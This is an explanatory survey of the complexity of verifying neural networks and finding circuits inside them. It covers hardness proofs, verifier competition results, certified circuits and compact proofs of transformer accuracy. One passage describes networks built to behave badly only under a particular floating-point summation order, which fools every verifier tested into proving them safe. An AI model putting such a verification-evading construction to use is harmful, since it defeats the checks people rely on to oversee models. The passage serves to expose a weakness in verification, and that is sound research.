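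In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) give strong evidence that no such method exists. They prove that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, $d$. Under a standard assumption, no algorithm can solve the problem in time bounded by a factor that depends only on $d$, such as $2^d$, multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. Even with a single input, the problem is NP-hard if the number of layers can grow.

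Froese and colleagues also concluded that going through the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method. Their proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT, which Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, disproved that hypothesis, so the conclusion is no longer proven. The W[1] result needs only a weaker assumption, which may still be true.

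Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can be even harder to verify. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether there is any text that makes a given transformer encoder return "yes". The question is undecidable for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study. With fixed-width arithmetic it becomes decidable, but in some cases it is NEXPTIME-hard. No polynomial-time method can solve a NEXPTIME-hard problem, even if P equals NP. Such problems also lie outside NP, so even when a text that triggers a "yes" exists, there may be no short certificate to prove it, because the shortest such text may be exponentially longer than the description of the network. A modest limit on the length of the text restores the short certificate.

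### Branch and bound

The most successful verifiers combine quick but crude bounds on the output with splitting the problem into cases. The network that finds the larger of two numbers is small enough to show how this works. Its units are $P = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$, $Q = \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1)$ and $R = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2)$, and its output is $(P + Q + R)/2$. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1.

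1. The program first looks for a counterexample by trying some inputs and nudging them in whichever direction raises the output. Here there is none to find.
2. It then works out a range for each unit. $P$ and $Q$ are at most 1, and $R$ is at most 2, so the output is at most $(1 + 1 + 2)/2 = 2$. This bound is too weak, because $P$ and $Q$ can't both be 1 at the same time.
3. To take account of how the units depend on one another, the program replaces ReLUs with straight lines. $R$ is easy, since $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative and $R$ simply equals it. $P$ and $Q$ are "unstable", meaning that they may be on or off. When $p$ is between $-1$ and 1, $\mathrm{relu}(p)$ is never above $(p+1)/2$, the line that joins its values at the two ends. So $P$ is at most $(x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$ and $Q$ is at most $(x_2 - x_1 + 1)/2$. These add up to 1, and the output is therefore at most $(1 + x_1 + x_2)/2$, which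 is at most 1.5.
4. The bound is still too weak, so the program branches on whether $P$ is on or off. If $P$ is on, $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, $Q$ is off and the output is exactly $x_1$. If $P$ is off, the output is exactly $x_2$. Neither can exceed 1, which completes the proof.

In a larger network, the program repeats these steps within each branch until it has closed every branch, found a counterexample or run out of time. With $k$ unstable units there can be $2^k$ branches. Good straight-line bounds keep the number down by closing a branch while many of its units are still undecided. The leading programs adjust the slopes of the lines to get the tightest bound they can, and process many branches at once on graphics processors. (Researchers also use verifiers to certify circuits, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).)

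The finished tree of cases can serve as a proof that others can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes proofs in which each final case comes with a list of numbers that lets a checker confirm, by simple arithmetic, that the case contains no counterexample. The checker must go through the verifier's entire search tree, though it does no searching of its own. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits, and therefore the size of the proof, could be exponential in the number of neurons.

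### What verifiers achieved in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen verifiers performed on the same problems. The main track had 3,373 problems, with an average time limit of 141 seconds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), finding proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built over two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

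| Networks | Parameters | Numbers in an input | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% |
| 3-SAT formulas written as networks | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62% |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 80% |
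| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

Verification programs can prove these properties without checking every input separately. Each question about the vision transformers covers all images made by changing any of 3,072 values by at most one step out of 255. That allows up to $3^{3072}$ images, or more than $10^{1465}$, yet α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 123 such sets in at most 100 seconds each. Progress has also been fast. Some of the ACAS Xu questions, the case study in *Reluplex*, originally took days or never finished, but three programs have now settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per question.

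The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. VGGNet-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but some of the questions about it allow only one pixel to change. Rewriting a network can also make proofs harder to find, even if the network still computes the same thing. One benchmark uses networks rewritten so that units that were always on or always off become unstable. The two best programs still settled all 120 of its questions.

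The percentages do not describe typical questions, because the people who propose benchmarks often remove the easy ones. In Kaulen's less selective set of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers, α,β-CROWN settled 95% within 1,000 seconds each. But these networks were trained with a method designed to make them provably robust, which lowers accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 classifier at the smaller of two perturbation sizes labelled 84% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove it both correct and robust for 66%.

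Most of the questions also cover only inputs very close to a chosen one. The safety certificates for controllers are an exception because they have to hold over the whole range of states, but those networks have at most 4,000 parameters. A language model with a trillion parameters would be about 7,000 times as large as VGGNet-16, and a claim about all its prompts would cover far more than the inputs close to one prompt.

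The lack of short certificates affects how verifiers are scored. A verifier must submit any counterexample it finds, and the organisers check it by running the network. An answer of "no counterexample" requires no proof and counts as correct unless another program finds one. ACT, a verifier that came tenth overall, answered "no counterexample" to all 200 questions about vision transformers and received full marks. It may have a better method for transformers than α,β-CROWN, or it may have a bug. ACT lost points on other benchmarks for ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, so I would not rely on its 200 answers without proofs. The organisers hope to require proofs eventually.

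### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

A correct proof may not apply to the network that people use. Verifiers normally reason about exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In double-precision arithmetic, $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1, but $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0 because $2^{53} + 1$ needs one more binary digit than the format can store. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time.

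In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) misled every verifier they tested by building networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the arithmetic. For example, suppose a network contains the sum $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ and misbehaves only when the result is 0. In exact arithmetic the result is always 1, so a verifier can correctly prove that the network is safe. But a computer that adds from left to right gets 0, which triggers the bad behaviour. Making the verifier more precise doesn't help, because the computer that runs the network still rounds.

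Even when developers are honest, it can be unclear what a proof is about. Verifiers receive networks as ONNX files, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) points out that ONNX has no formal semantics, or mathematical definition of what a file computes. For the competition, Ladner and colleagues had to choose one version of one program as the reference. They accept a counterexample only if that program reproduces it exactly, and acknowledge that borderline cases could have different results in other programs or versions.

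The argument from enumeration avoids this problem if one runs the deployed program itself and tries every order of operations the hardware might use. For a proof, a more practical remedy is to change the deployment. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, where one can bound the rounding error and so prove properties of the network that actually runs.

### Properties that nobody can write down

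Verification also requires a precise set of forbidden outputs for each input. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of a program that recognises animals. Proving it correct would require a mathematical definition of which images show a dog, and such a definition would probably make the network unnecessary.

Researchers therefore tend to prove the properties they can state. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) observes that they have concentrated on a narrow class of these, above all local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's label for it. This is a limited substitute for correctness, since a network can give the same wrong label to an image and every slight variation of it. Local robustness also can't hold around every image without causing errors. A long enough series of imperceptible changes turns a picture of a dog into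 a picture of a cat, so a network whose label never changed along the way would call both of them dogs. Someone has to choose the images around which the label should stay fixed, and the proofs cover only small changes to those images.

Another option is to let a second network supply the missing definition. One competition benchmark uses a network that generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance. No formula defines what such a picture looks like, so the benchmark adds a second network that estimates the distance from the picture. The property to prove is that this estimate stays close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 questions, proving the property in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12. But the proofs are about the two networks together. If the second network estimates the distance wrongly for some picture, the property can hold even though the vehicle is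 at the wrong distance or missing.

Language poses the same problem. Part of another benchmark, safeNLP, tests a small classifier that should recognise when someone asks whether a chatbot is human, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. Its designers turned each question and some rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers and took the smallest box that contains them all. The task is to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box, or to find a point where it doesn't. Across the whole benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. However, a counterexample in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording that the designers didn't think of may fall outside it.

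## How hard is it to find the parts of a network that cause a behaviour?

A verifier starts with a written property and tries to prove it. Someone looking for a circuit must first choose which parts of the network to keep, then check that those parts produce the behaviour. The number of possible choices is enormous, but that doesn't by itself make the problem hard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, give the example of linking a set of points using the shortest total length of connections. The number of possible solutions grows exponentially with the number of points, yet a simple method quickly finds the best one.

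Adolfi and colleagues' paper is the first systematic study of how hard circuit discovery is. It looks at a network's internal parts, but it builds on earlier work about inputs, which asked, for instance, how hard it is to find a few pixels that determine the label whatever values the other pixels take. Pablo Barceló and colleagues used such questions in 2020 to compare neural networks with simpler models, and Shahaf Bassan, Guy Amir and Guy Katz used them in 2024 to compare local explanations with global ones.

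### Finding a circuit for one input

The results are about networks that are plain stacks of ReLU layers with a yes-or-no output. Transformers contain such stacks, so the results are also relevant to attempts to find circuits of individual neurons in language models. A circuit keeps some of the network's units and the connections among them, and drops the rest. It is sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network on that input. The whole network is trivially sufficient, so the question is whether there is a sufficient circuit with at most $u$ units.

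This question is NP-hard, because a network can encode the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The network has four layers:

1. The first layer is a single input unit, which receives a 1.
2. The second has a unit for each person, which copies the input.
3. The third has a unit for each pair of friends. It computes $\mathrm{relu}(a + b - 1)$ from the two friends' units, so it is 1 if the circuit contains both of them and 0 otherwise.
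4. The output unit adds up the third layer, subtracts 44,849 and returns "yes" if the result is positive.

A group of 300 people contains 44,850 pairs, so 300 mutual friends can exist only if there are at least 44,850 friendships. When there are that many, the whole network returns "yes". A circuit of at most 45,152 units that also returns "yes" needs the input unit, the output unit and at least 44,850 friendship units, which leaves room for at most 300 people. That many friendships can fit only if there are exactly 300 people and every pair are friends. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find the 300 friends.

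A single run shows whether a proposed circuit works for one input, so the problem is in NP. It is also NP-hard, which makes it NP-complete.

The problem is hard even for shallow networks, since this one has only four layers. Looking only for small circuits doesn't help either. A network of 1,000 units has about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ subsets of size 10, and testing them all at a million per second would take eight billion years. The search would be more feasible if the problem were fixed-parameter tractable, which means that the running time can grow arbitrarily fast with one chosen quantity, the parameter (here the size of the circuit), but stays polynomial in everything else.

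Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding the parts of a network that cause a behaviour is W[1]-hard, like verification with few inputs. The problem is therefore not fixed-parameter tractable unless a standard assumption fails, even if the depth, the circuit size, the weights and the numbers of inputs and outputs are all parameters. It is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the total number of parts, but this only means that one can try every subset when there are few parts. For example, a model divided into 20 large blocks has about a million subsets to test.

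### Finding a circuit for every input

If a circuit has to match the network on every possible input, having the circuit is no longer enough to check quickly that it is correct. Checking it means proving that two networks always agree, which is itself a verification problem. The problem is then to decide whether there is a circuit such that, for every input, its output equals the network's. Questions of the form "Is there an $X$ such that, for every $Y$, a quick test succeeds?" make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written $\Sigma_2^p$. The first level, NP, consists of questions of the form "Is there an $X$ such that a quick test succeeds?" A chess player faces a problem similar to the second kind when looking for a move to which the opponent has no good reply.

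Finding a small circuit that is sufficient for every input is complete for this second level, meaning that it belongs there and is as hard as anything else in it. The proof starts from a puzzle about rules. Suppose a rulebook covers every possible case, with each rule applying to cases that have three particular features. Can we keep only $k$ of the rules and still cover every case? The corresponding network has a unit for each rule and outputs 1 if any rule applies, so it outputs 1 on every input. A circuit that does the same has to keep enough rules to cover everything. (An extra unit forces it to keep the parts that read the features.)

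One can translate the one-input problem into a 3-SAT formula of reasonable size and run a SAT solver on it, which often works well. No such translation exists for the global problem unless the second level of the polynomial hierarchy is no harder than NP.

Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful in tests often fail on other data. It may, but another, simpler explanation is that researchers usually test circuits on samples, and a circuit chosen to fit a sample can fail elsewhere even if a global one would have been easy to find.

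### Other questions about parts

Besides sufficient circuits, researchers look for units they could remove, or overwrite with values from another run, to change what the network does.

| Question | For listed inputs | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is some small set of units enough on its own? (sufficient circuit) | NP-complete | Complete for the second level |
| Does removing some small set change the output? (ablation) | NP-complete | NP-hard |
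| Does fixing some small set at a given value change the output? (clamping) | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does copying some small set's values from another run also carry over that run's output? (patching) | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does some small set overlap every sufficient circuit? (necessary circuit) | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any $k$ units from a given set? (robustness) | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
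| How many sufficient circuits of limited size are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |

Robustness matters to anyone who wonders whether a safety behaviour would survive damage or tampering. As with verification, a "no" has a short certificate, here a subset of the given units whose removal changes the output, but the reassuring "yes" does not. If only 20 units are given, one can try removing every subset, so for a listed input the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of given units.

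The last row concerns #P, the class of problems that involve counting certificates instead of deciding whether one exists. These can be extremely hard. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a computer with instant answers to #P questions could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time. Counting the sufficient circuits would be useful because, if they are common, even a crude search will probably find one. The count would also show how many rival explanations there are.

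The problem is still hard if we accept a slightly larger circuit. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to get as close as we like to the size of the smallest sufficient circuit. The same is true of the search problems for ablation, clamping and patching. Under other widely held assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three kinds of method that use randomness or tolerate occasional errors.

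The hard problems involve sets of units whose effects depend on one another. Questions about single units are much easier. For example, we can find the neurons that are active on every picture in one list and inactive on every picture in another by running the network on all the pictures and recording which neurons are active. This is still easy if we also require that silencing the neuron changes some behaviour, because we can silence the neurons one at a time.

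### Settling for one breaking point

Adolfi and colleagues also looked for weaker goals that are still useful. They call a sufficient circuit quasi-minimal if it contains at least one known breaking point, a unit whose removal would stop the circuit from working. An algorithm can find such a circuit in polynomial time for a given list of inputs.

In this method, we put the units in some order and imagine removing them one at a time. The whole network works and the empty one doesn't, so at some point a single removal must turn a working circuit into a broken one. To find such a point, we test the circuit with half the units removed. If it works, we search the second half of the removals in the same way, and if it doesn't, we search the first half. A network with a million units needs only about 20 tests.

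The resulting circuit may be much larger than necessary. If the first unit in the order is indispensable, the method can return the entire network, which satisfies the definition. Starting with units that seem to matter little makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

ACDC, an automated method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues proposed in 2023, goes through a network's components one at a time and removes those that have little effect on the behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in the table. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that it still gives interesting results because it is good at finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would also explain why its circuits often contain superfluous parts. Researchers don't yet know whether there is a fast way to find quasi-minimal circuits that work for every input.

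### Four meanings of "minimal"

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes quasi-minimality from three stronger conditions, using a toy circuit with two binary inputs. Its six units are

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0,$$

where $\oplus$ stands for XOR. The output is the XOR of all six. Anything XORed with itself gives 0, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the output is just $x_2$. Of the 64 subsets of units, 16 also compute $x_2$ correctly on all four inputs.

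| Kind of minimality | Condition | Example | Subsets that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular unit breaks the circuit | all six units | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of units breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | $v_1$ | 1 |

The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit is $v_1$ to $v_5$, but that circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output. The full set of six illustrates the difference better, because we can remove $v_6$ without changing the output. Local minimality is still a weak condition. In the circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$, for example, we can remove $v_2$ and $v_3$ together, though not either one alone. We can't remove any part of the circuit $v_2, v_4$, but it is twice as large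 as the smallest circuit.

Every method that removes one unit at a time fails on this example. Starting from all six units, such a method can remove only $v_6$. It then cannot remove any of the remaining five, even though $v_1$ alone would be enough.

A single pass through the units does not always produce a subset-minimal circuit, because adding a unit to a working circuit can break it. For instance, $v_1$ may work alone but fail together with $v_2$. If adding units never broke a circuit, a unit that was indispensable in a larger circuit would remain so in a smaller one, and a single pass would always be enough.

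*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a stricter test of faithfulness, under which a faithful circuit stays faithful when units are added to it. The circuit's output must stay close to the network's whatever values the dropped units take, within a range that covers all their values on the chosen inputs, instead of being tested with those units held at zero. Adding a unit to the circuit replaces an arbitrary value with the actual one, which the test already covered. The proof assumes that any combination of values in the range is allowed.

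### What certification costs

A test over a continuous range of inputs or activations needs a verifier. For a range of inputs, the method joins the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, then tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. The search drops a component only if the proof succeeds.

The researchers compared this with an otherwise identical search that checks agreement only on sampled inputs. They used four small image networks, one each for handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The parts were neurons in the MNIST network and image filters in the others. For each dataset, they ran the search on 100 batches of images and recorded how many circuits stayed within the tolerance on every image close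 to those in the batch.

| Dataset | Sampling: time | Sampling: parts kept | Sampling: robust | Certification: time | Certification: parts kept | Certification: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 | 100% |
| GTSRB | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 | 100% |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 | 100% |

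The method never removes a part without a proof, so its 100% figures are guaranteed and less informative than the sampling results. The circuits found by sampling failed more than half the time on every dataset. Avoiding those failures took few extra parts but about 2,000 times as much computation time on MNIST and 13,000 times as much on CIFAR-10.

A second experiment kept the inputs fixed and let the dropped units take any values they have on nearby images. Circuits found by holding those units at zero failed in 42% to 62% of cases. Certification again prevented these failures, but took up to 90 minutes per circuit. On MNIST, the certified circuits were also smaller, averaging 17 neurons instead of 20.

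These guarantees fall between local and global ones. They cover infinitely many images, but only images that are very close to the listed ones.

### Are trained networks easier than the worst case?

The hardness results rely on networks built to encode problems such as a puzzle about Facebook friends, and nobody trains a network to do that. Circuits in real networks may therefore be easier to find than these results suggest. Similarly, the simplex method is fast on most linear programs, although it can take exponential time on the cubes that Klee and Minty constructed.

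Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think the evidence is against it. They defend worst-case analysis because it shows what one can do without assuming anything about trained networks, about which little is known. They also point to experiments in which different methods found different circuits, or circuits that weren't faithful. They add that redundancy would make a circuit easier to find but would also create more rival explanations.

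But poor results from existing methods are weak evidence that the problem is hard, because they can have other causes. In the experiments on input ranges, both versions used the same greedy search and kept a similar number of parts, and differed only in the test. So the sampled circuits seem to have failed because the test was too lenient, not because robust circuits of about that size were hard to find.

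The same paper has some evidence that even the smallest circuits can sometimes be found. Suppose that disturbing unit 1 is enough to break the behaviour, and that disturbing units 2 and 3 together also breaks it. Any circuit that passes the stricter test must then contain unit 1 and at least one of the other two, so it has at least two units. Collecting more of these "blocking sets" raises the lower bound. Computing the bound is NP-hard, but existing solvers often handle it well. In some runs, the greedy search found a circuit whose size equalled the bound, so no smaller one existed. Choosing the parts was manageable in those networks, and checking took most of the time.

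Verifiers can't yet do this for large models. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) instead certify that a circuit would stay the same if the set of examples used to find it changed slightly. They run an existing circuit-finding method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep only the components that it selects almost every time. This agreement lets them guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, deleting or replacing up to $r$ examples wouldn't change the circuit. In their main experiments on images $r$ is only 1, but it can reach 59 with larger sets of examples. The runs share most of their computation, so the whole procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single run.

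On three tasks for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the stable circuits had 38% to 75% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were equally accurate. This suggests that the ordinary circuits were far from minimal and that a method that needs little compute can find much smaller ones.

However, a stable circuit need not be a faithful one. For image networks, Anani and colleagues look for a circuit for each class, such as "crocodile", and measure how often it labels pictures of that class correctly, so a circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the circuits must have disagreed with the network on at least 87% of the pictures, on average. The circuits may be better than the network at labelling pictures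 of their own class, but faithful circuits would have reproduced the network's mistakes.

The benefit of structure is easier to show when the structure is explicit. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies which inputs can be removed from a system without changing its decisions. One example is a decision tree that recognises handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible levels of brightness. Eleven of the blocks are enough to determine all the tree's answers on 510 test images, but it takes 15 to do so on all 4.3 billion possible images. Each of the tree's 121 endpoints covers a box-shaped region of images with the same answer, so a program could establish this by comparing at most 7,260 pairs of regions instead of going through every image.

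Without such structure, deciding whether even one input can be safely removed is coNP-complete. Simas also shows where the second level of difficulty comes from. If every combination of input values can occur, the only minimal set of inputs to keep consists of every input that makes a difference somewhere. With no alternatives to choose between, deciding whether a set within a given size limit exists is still coNP-complete. If some combinations can't occur, there may be several minimal sets, and the problem moves up to the second level. Circuits inside a network are like the second case. In the toy example, $\{v_2, v_4\}$ and $\{v_3, v_5\}$ are both subset-minimal and share no units.

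Designers can also build in helpful structure from the start. An additive model passes each input through its own component and adds up the results. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that if each input has only a few possible values, the smallest set of inputs that fixes a decision can be found in polynomial time. Suppose a model approves a loan when the total is at least 0, and an applicant scores 3. Changing the applicant's income could lower the total by up to 4, their age by up to 2, and their postcode by up to 1. Holding income at its current value is enough to guarantee approval, because the other two inputs can lower the total by at most 3. In general, one fixes inputs in order of how far they could move the total toward the opposite decision, and stops when the remaining inputs can't change the outcome.

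Checking whether a proposed set of inputs is enough requires knowing the lowest value that each component can produce. Bassan and colleagues prove that even this check is coNP-hard when the inputs are continuous and the components are neural networks, because finding the lowest value of a deep component is a hard verification problem even if the component has only one input.

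## Does understanding a network make proofs about it shorter?

Verification programs such as α,β-CROWN apply the same procedure to every network, without using an explanation of how the network works. Someone who has an explanation should be able to write a shorter proof. For example, a few lines about two units were enough to prove that the XOR network never outputs more than 1. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) test explanations by using them to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy, then measuring how short the proofs are and how high the bounds are.

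### What the test measures

The guarantee is that the network gives the right answer on at least a fraction $b$ of all possible inputs. Its proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument, written once, that a certain calculation on the weights never returns more than the true accuracy, for any weights. The second is a record of that calculation for a particular network. The record is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the record. They measure the bound's tightness by dividing $b$ by the true accuracy.

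A proof about a network's accuracy could run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof as long as possible. It could also give 0 as a lower bound without using the weights. This bound takes no work and is always correct, but it is useless, and researchers call it vacuous. A good explanation of the network should allow a proof much shorter than one that checks every input, without making the bound much worse.

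No explanation fits a trained network perfectly, so a proof must also account for what the explanation leaves out. Researchers who test a circuit usually set the other parts of the network to zero or to typical values, but a proof has to assume that those parts take the most damaging values, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

They also define unexplained dimensionality, which is roughly how many numbers one would still have to read off the network to describe its behaviour if the explanation is right about its structure. For example, a network might take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and score each of 64 possible answers. Describing it as a black box takes 64 scores for each of the $64^4$ inputs, or $2^{30}$ numbers.

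### How attention finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention layer and no ReLU units, to output the largest of four numbers. Each started from different random weights. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could test them all, and they found an average accuracy of 99.92%.

Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. Here it gives each of the four numbers a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

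$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + e^{s_3} + e^{s_4}}.$$

Each number contributes to every possible answer. The network multiplies the contributions by the weights, adds them up and outputs the answer with the highest total.

This works because the network gives the most attention to the largest number and copies it. A number's score rises by about 1.24 when the number rises by 1. Since $e^{1.24}$ is about 3.4, each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. Each number also adds more to itself as the answer than to any other answer, except for numbers below about 7.

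If the input contains 50, 49 and two small numbers, 50 gets about 77% of the weight. With three 49s it gets only 53%, but with three 40s it gets more than 99.99%. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The last number can also have a small effect on the answer without going through attention.

### How each insight removes cases

Running the network on every input takes about $2^{47}$ operations. The first way to save work uses a property of averages. Suppose the input is (12, 50, 31, 8). If we ignore the small effects of position, the attention layer's preference for some wrong answer over 50 is a weighted average, so its value with both 12 and 31 present lies between its values with two 12s and with two 31s. So if the network is right on (12, 50, 12, 8) and (31, 50, 31, 8), it is also right on the original input.

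The proof therefore only has to cover inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most $64^3 = 262{,}144$ such combinations, and the proof uses the least favourable order for each. It also computes all the scores and contributions in advance, which fit into three tables of 64 by 64 entries and two small tables for the effects of position, or 12,800 numbers in total. This "cubic" proof takes $2^{25}$ operations, about four million times fewer than running every input would take.

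The next step uses the way attention favours large numbers. A number far below the largest gets so little weight that it hardly matters which number it is, so the proof can treat all such numbers alike and assume the worst one. That leaves at most 4,096 pairs of a largest and a last number. But the proof has to give up on inputs where another number comes too close to the largest, and count them as wrong. If every other number must either equal the largest or be at least $g$ below it, the share of inputs that qualify is about

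$$\left(\frac{65-g}{64}\right)^4,$$

which is 94% for $g = 2$ and 77% for $g = 5$.

Shorter proofs also lose accuracy by bounding quantities separately. Suppose a proof needs the lowest value of a sum whose two terms are $y$ and $-y$, where $y$ is between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but adding the lowest value of each term gives $-10$, as if $y$ could be 0 and 10 at once. Someone who knows which variable causes most of the variation can move the shared part from one term to the other before taking the minimum. In the sub-cubic proof, doing this raised the guaranteed accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation.

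Finally, the rows of the table of attention scores are nearly identical, because the scores hardly depend on the last number. The table is therefore close to rank one, which means that one row and one column of 64 numbers each can closely approximate all 4,096 entries. The most compressed proofs use this approximation and bound the remaining error.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
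|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic: at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic: numbers far below the largest treated alike | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic with rank-one attention scores | $2^{22}$ | 0.675 | $2^{12}$ |
| The same, with a cheaper limit on the error | $2^{21}$ | 0.316 | $2^{12}$ |
| The same, with a cheap limit on the last number's direct effect too | $2^{21}$ | 0.283 | $2^{13}$ |

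These are averages over the 151 networks. The guarantee gets weaker down the table because each proof discards more detail than the one above it and has to assume the worst case for what it discards. On average the networks get only about 13,000 inputs wrong, but the cubic proof cannot rule out almost 800,000 errors. However, among proofs of the same type, the bounds tended to be better for networks that fit the explanation more closely, meaning their attention scores were closer to rank one.

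The last three rows save no work at this size. The researchers found no efficient way to handle the table of contributions, and as long as a proof requires calculating that table in full, simplifying the others makes little difference.

The savings are much larger for longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input is possible only in principle, because it would take about $2^{148}$ operations, or $2^{70}$ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

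### Small errors that might all add up

The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. After the researchers removed the main pattern from each matrix, the remainders looked like noise. Multiplying the remainders together shows that, in the network they studied most closely, this noise changes the difference between two numbers' scores by less than 1.85. The scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7 on the same scale, so the noise is harmless.

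But multiplying the matrices takes a lot of computation, which a short proof is meant to avoid. If the proof uses only the most that each matrix can stretch its input, the limit on the noise has to allow for all four stretching the same direction as much as possible. The limit then rises to 43, enough for a number six below the largest to get more attention than the largest. A measure of each matrix's size that takes even less computation gives a limit of 2,732, which would let any number get more attention than any other.

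Gross and colleagues found a better method that gives 5.67, but its fastest version gives 97, about 14 times the difference between neighbouring numbers. Requiring a gap of 14 already limits the guarantee to 40%. This is why the last two proofs in the table do so badly.

More layers make the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a standard rule for how errors build up in a description of a network:

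$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l.$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the total error after layer $l$, $\delta_l$ is the error the description adds at that layer, and $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. Suppose the description adds an error of 0.01 at every layer, and each layer can at most double the error it receives.

| Layers | Errors point in random directions and never grow | Errors all point the same way but never grow | Every layer doubles earlier errors |
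|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 10,486 |

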